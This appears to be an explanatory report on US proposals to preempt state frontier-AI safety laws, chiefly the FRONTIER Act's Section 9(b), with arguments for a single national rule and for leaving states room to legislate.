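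Utah showed that White House pressure could help stop a state bill even without a federal law. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from those with popular chatbots that children might use, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a seat there and plans to bring it back.

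In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

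It was unclear exactly which laws that phrase covered. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) named California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on watermarking AI content, and said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to read the phrase more broadly. No earlier preemption law had used it, but the Supreme Court had once stopped California from avoiding a federal ban on state regulation of slaughterhouses by prohibiting the sale of certain meat. Under that approach, a state law on chatbots for children might also be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

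Under the draft's sunset clause, the federal disclosure and audit duties would have expired on the same day as the freeze unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said the clause would force Congress to stay engaged. But if Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers just as the federal duties disappeared, and any state without its own law would have to write one from scratch.

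Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while unions, consumer groups and AI safety organisations opposed it. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

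*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December.

### What the FRONTIER Act would open and close

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. This is much narrower than the June draft and doesn't affect state laws that protect children or regulate how people use AI. However, Section 9 has no expiry date. The earlier three-year limit was removed, though some people still attribute it to the Act.

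In exchange, the federal government would gain powers that no state has. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each.

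The government has already improvised something similar. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock recounts that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and he thinks the legal basis may have been weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some improvised responses, but companies would get a hearing and could go to court.

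The override covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. Only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on a frontier model but earned almost nothing would have neither duty, and no state could impose one, because Section 9 protects AI developers of every size.

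Incident reporting has a similar gap. The federal duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but states could not require reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, including those below that threshold. A new office in the Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them. If a model like DeepSeek-R1, trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount, turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could make its developer report incidents.

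The timing could leave another gap, because developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, but Section 9 has no delayed start. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its law, SB 53, months before the federal duties began. The word "new" could spare existing laws, but the bill does not define it, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

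States might lose their mildest options and keep one of the harshest. Section 9 stops them from requiring disclosures, audits or outside approval before a release. A flat ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped, does not clearly fall into any of the three areas, though a court could still find that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

The bill also overrides state law on liability. The largest developers would have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. After a catastrophe, people could sue one of these organisations only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just careless work. Turning Section 9(b) into a floor would not by itself remove these limits.

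### The November proposal and the new Congress

On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that would make that switch, letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

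Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so from January they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they will still need 60 votes to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. To override a veto, they would need the votes of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

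The same arithmetic shows how lasting a ceiling could be. Even a majority this large could not repeal one if the president objected.

States are likely to act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. At a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

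### The case for one national rule

Technology companies object mainly to a patchwork of differing state requirements. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the conference an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define the same AI product differently. Schruers argued that small businesses suffer most, and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard.

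The CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the CCIA made its own assumptions about both. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as he assumed, and tax revenue changed in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion.

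The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, and only a few laws concern frontier developers. Section 9(b) would leave most of the others in place, so the estimate is of little use for judging the benefits of the FRONTIER Act.

For frontier developers, the patchwork of state laws was still small in late 2026. A company can usually satisfy the California, New York and Illinois laws by following the strictest of the three. In April, Winter and Bullock called the worry about a patchwork of frontier laws "almost purely hypothetical". It will become more realistic if many more states write their own versions.

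A stronger argument for a national rule is that the federal government could make disclosure work better. SB 53 lets xAI comply with a framework that Bullock calls barebones, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for every framework. It could also license auditors and police their conflicts of interest, whereas Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. But Congress could create these powers without blocking stricter state laws, so this argument supports federal regulation more than it supports preventing states from going further.

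### The case for leaving states room

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act itself borrows heavily from California's law. Fiefia also argues that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold during a three-year freeze.

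Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9(b) divides authority in a similar way, but it would also block the core of his bill.

States also provide a backup if Congress is deadlocked. In the earlier example, suppose Congress has a 40% chance of deciding to respond in time, while detecting the risk and carrying out the response each have a 90% chance of success. If only Congress can act, waiting has an expected cost of 14.2, compared with 10 for restricting AI now. Suppose two large states can also act, each with an independent 40% chance of deciding in time, and any one of the three could prevent the harm. The chance that at least one decides in time rises to 78%, and the expected cost of waiting falls to 8.2.

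This overstates the benefit, because legislatures respond to the same events and the same lobbyists, and one state's rule may not apply to developers elsewhere. More legislatures also mean more false alarms. If each had a 10% chance of restricting a harmless technology, the expected cost with three legislatures would rise to about 9.6, and waiting would be only slightly better than restricting now.

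### Has Congress settled its own approach?

Winter and Bullock propose that Congress override state law on a problem only after deciding how the federal government will handle it. That decision could be to deregulate, as Congress did with airlines in 1978. They say the United States has always followed this order with emerging technologies, and that the 2025 moratorium would have been the first exception.

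The moratorium clearly failed the test, since Congress had decided nothing. Executive Order 14365 and the letter to Utah were also meant to stop state rules before any federal ones existed. The June draft did better on frontier safety, but it could have blocked state laws on children's chatbots without replacing them. Bullock therefore thought the draft would do more harm than good, although he considered it reasonable to replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with federal ones.

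Section 9(b) nearly makes that swap, but it also protects developers that have no matching federal duty, and it takes effect before the federal duties do. Congress could fix both problems by applying the override only to developers that have the equivalent federal duty, starting on the day that duty begins.

A federal floor passes more easily because Congress has to agree only on a minimum. States can go further if the minimum proves too low, before Congress raises it, but only the federal government can lower it if it proves too high. Courts or an agency would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". This can be hard to judge if, for example, a state gives companies more time to report incidents but also requires them to report near misses.

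The greater risk is that one state could stop waiting and, in effect, decide for the whole country. If California required a licence before release, leading developers would have to obtain one or give up a huge market, whatever Congress and the other states preferred. Congress could reduce this risk by setting minimum rules for disclosure, audits and incident reports, which states could exceed, while reserving for itself the power to require licences or ban releases. By Winter and Bullock's reasoning, it should take that power from the states only once a federal agency can stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the legal authority to do so, but the department would still need staff who could judge when to use it.
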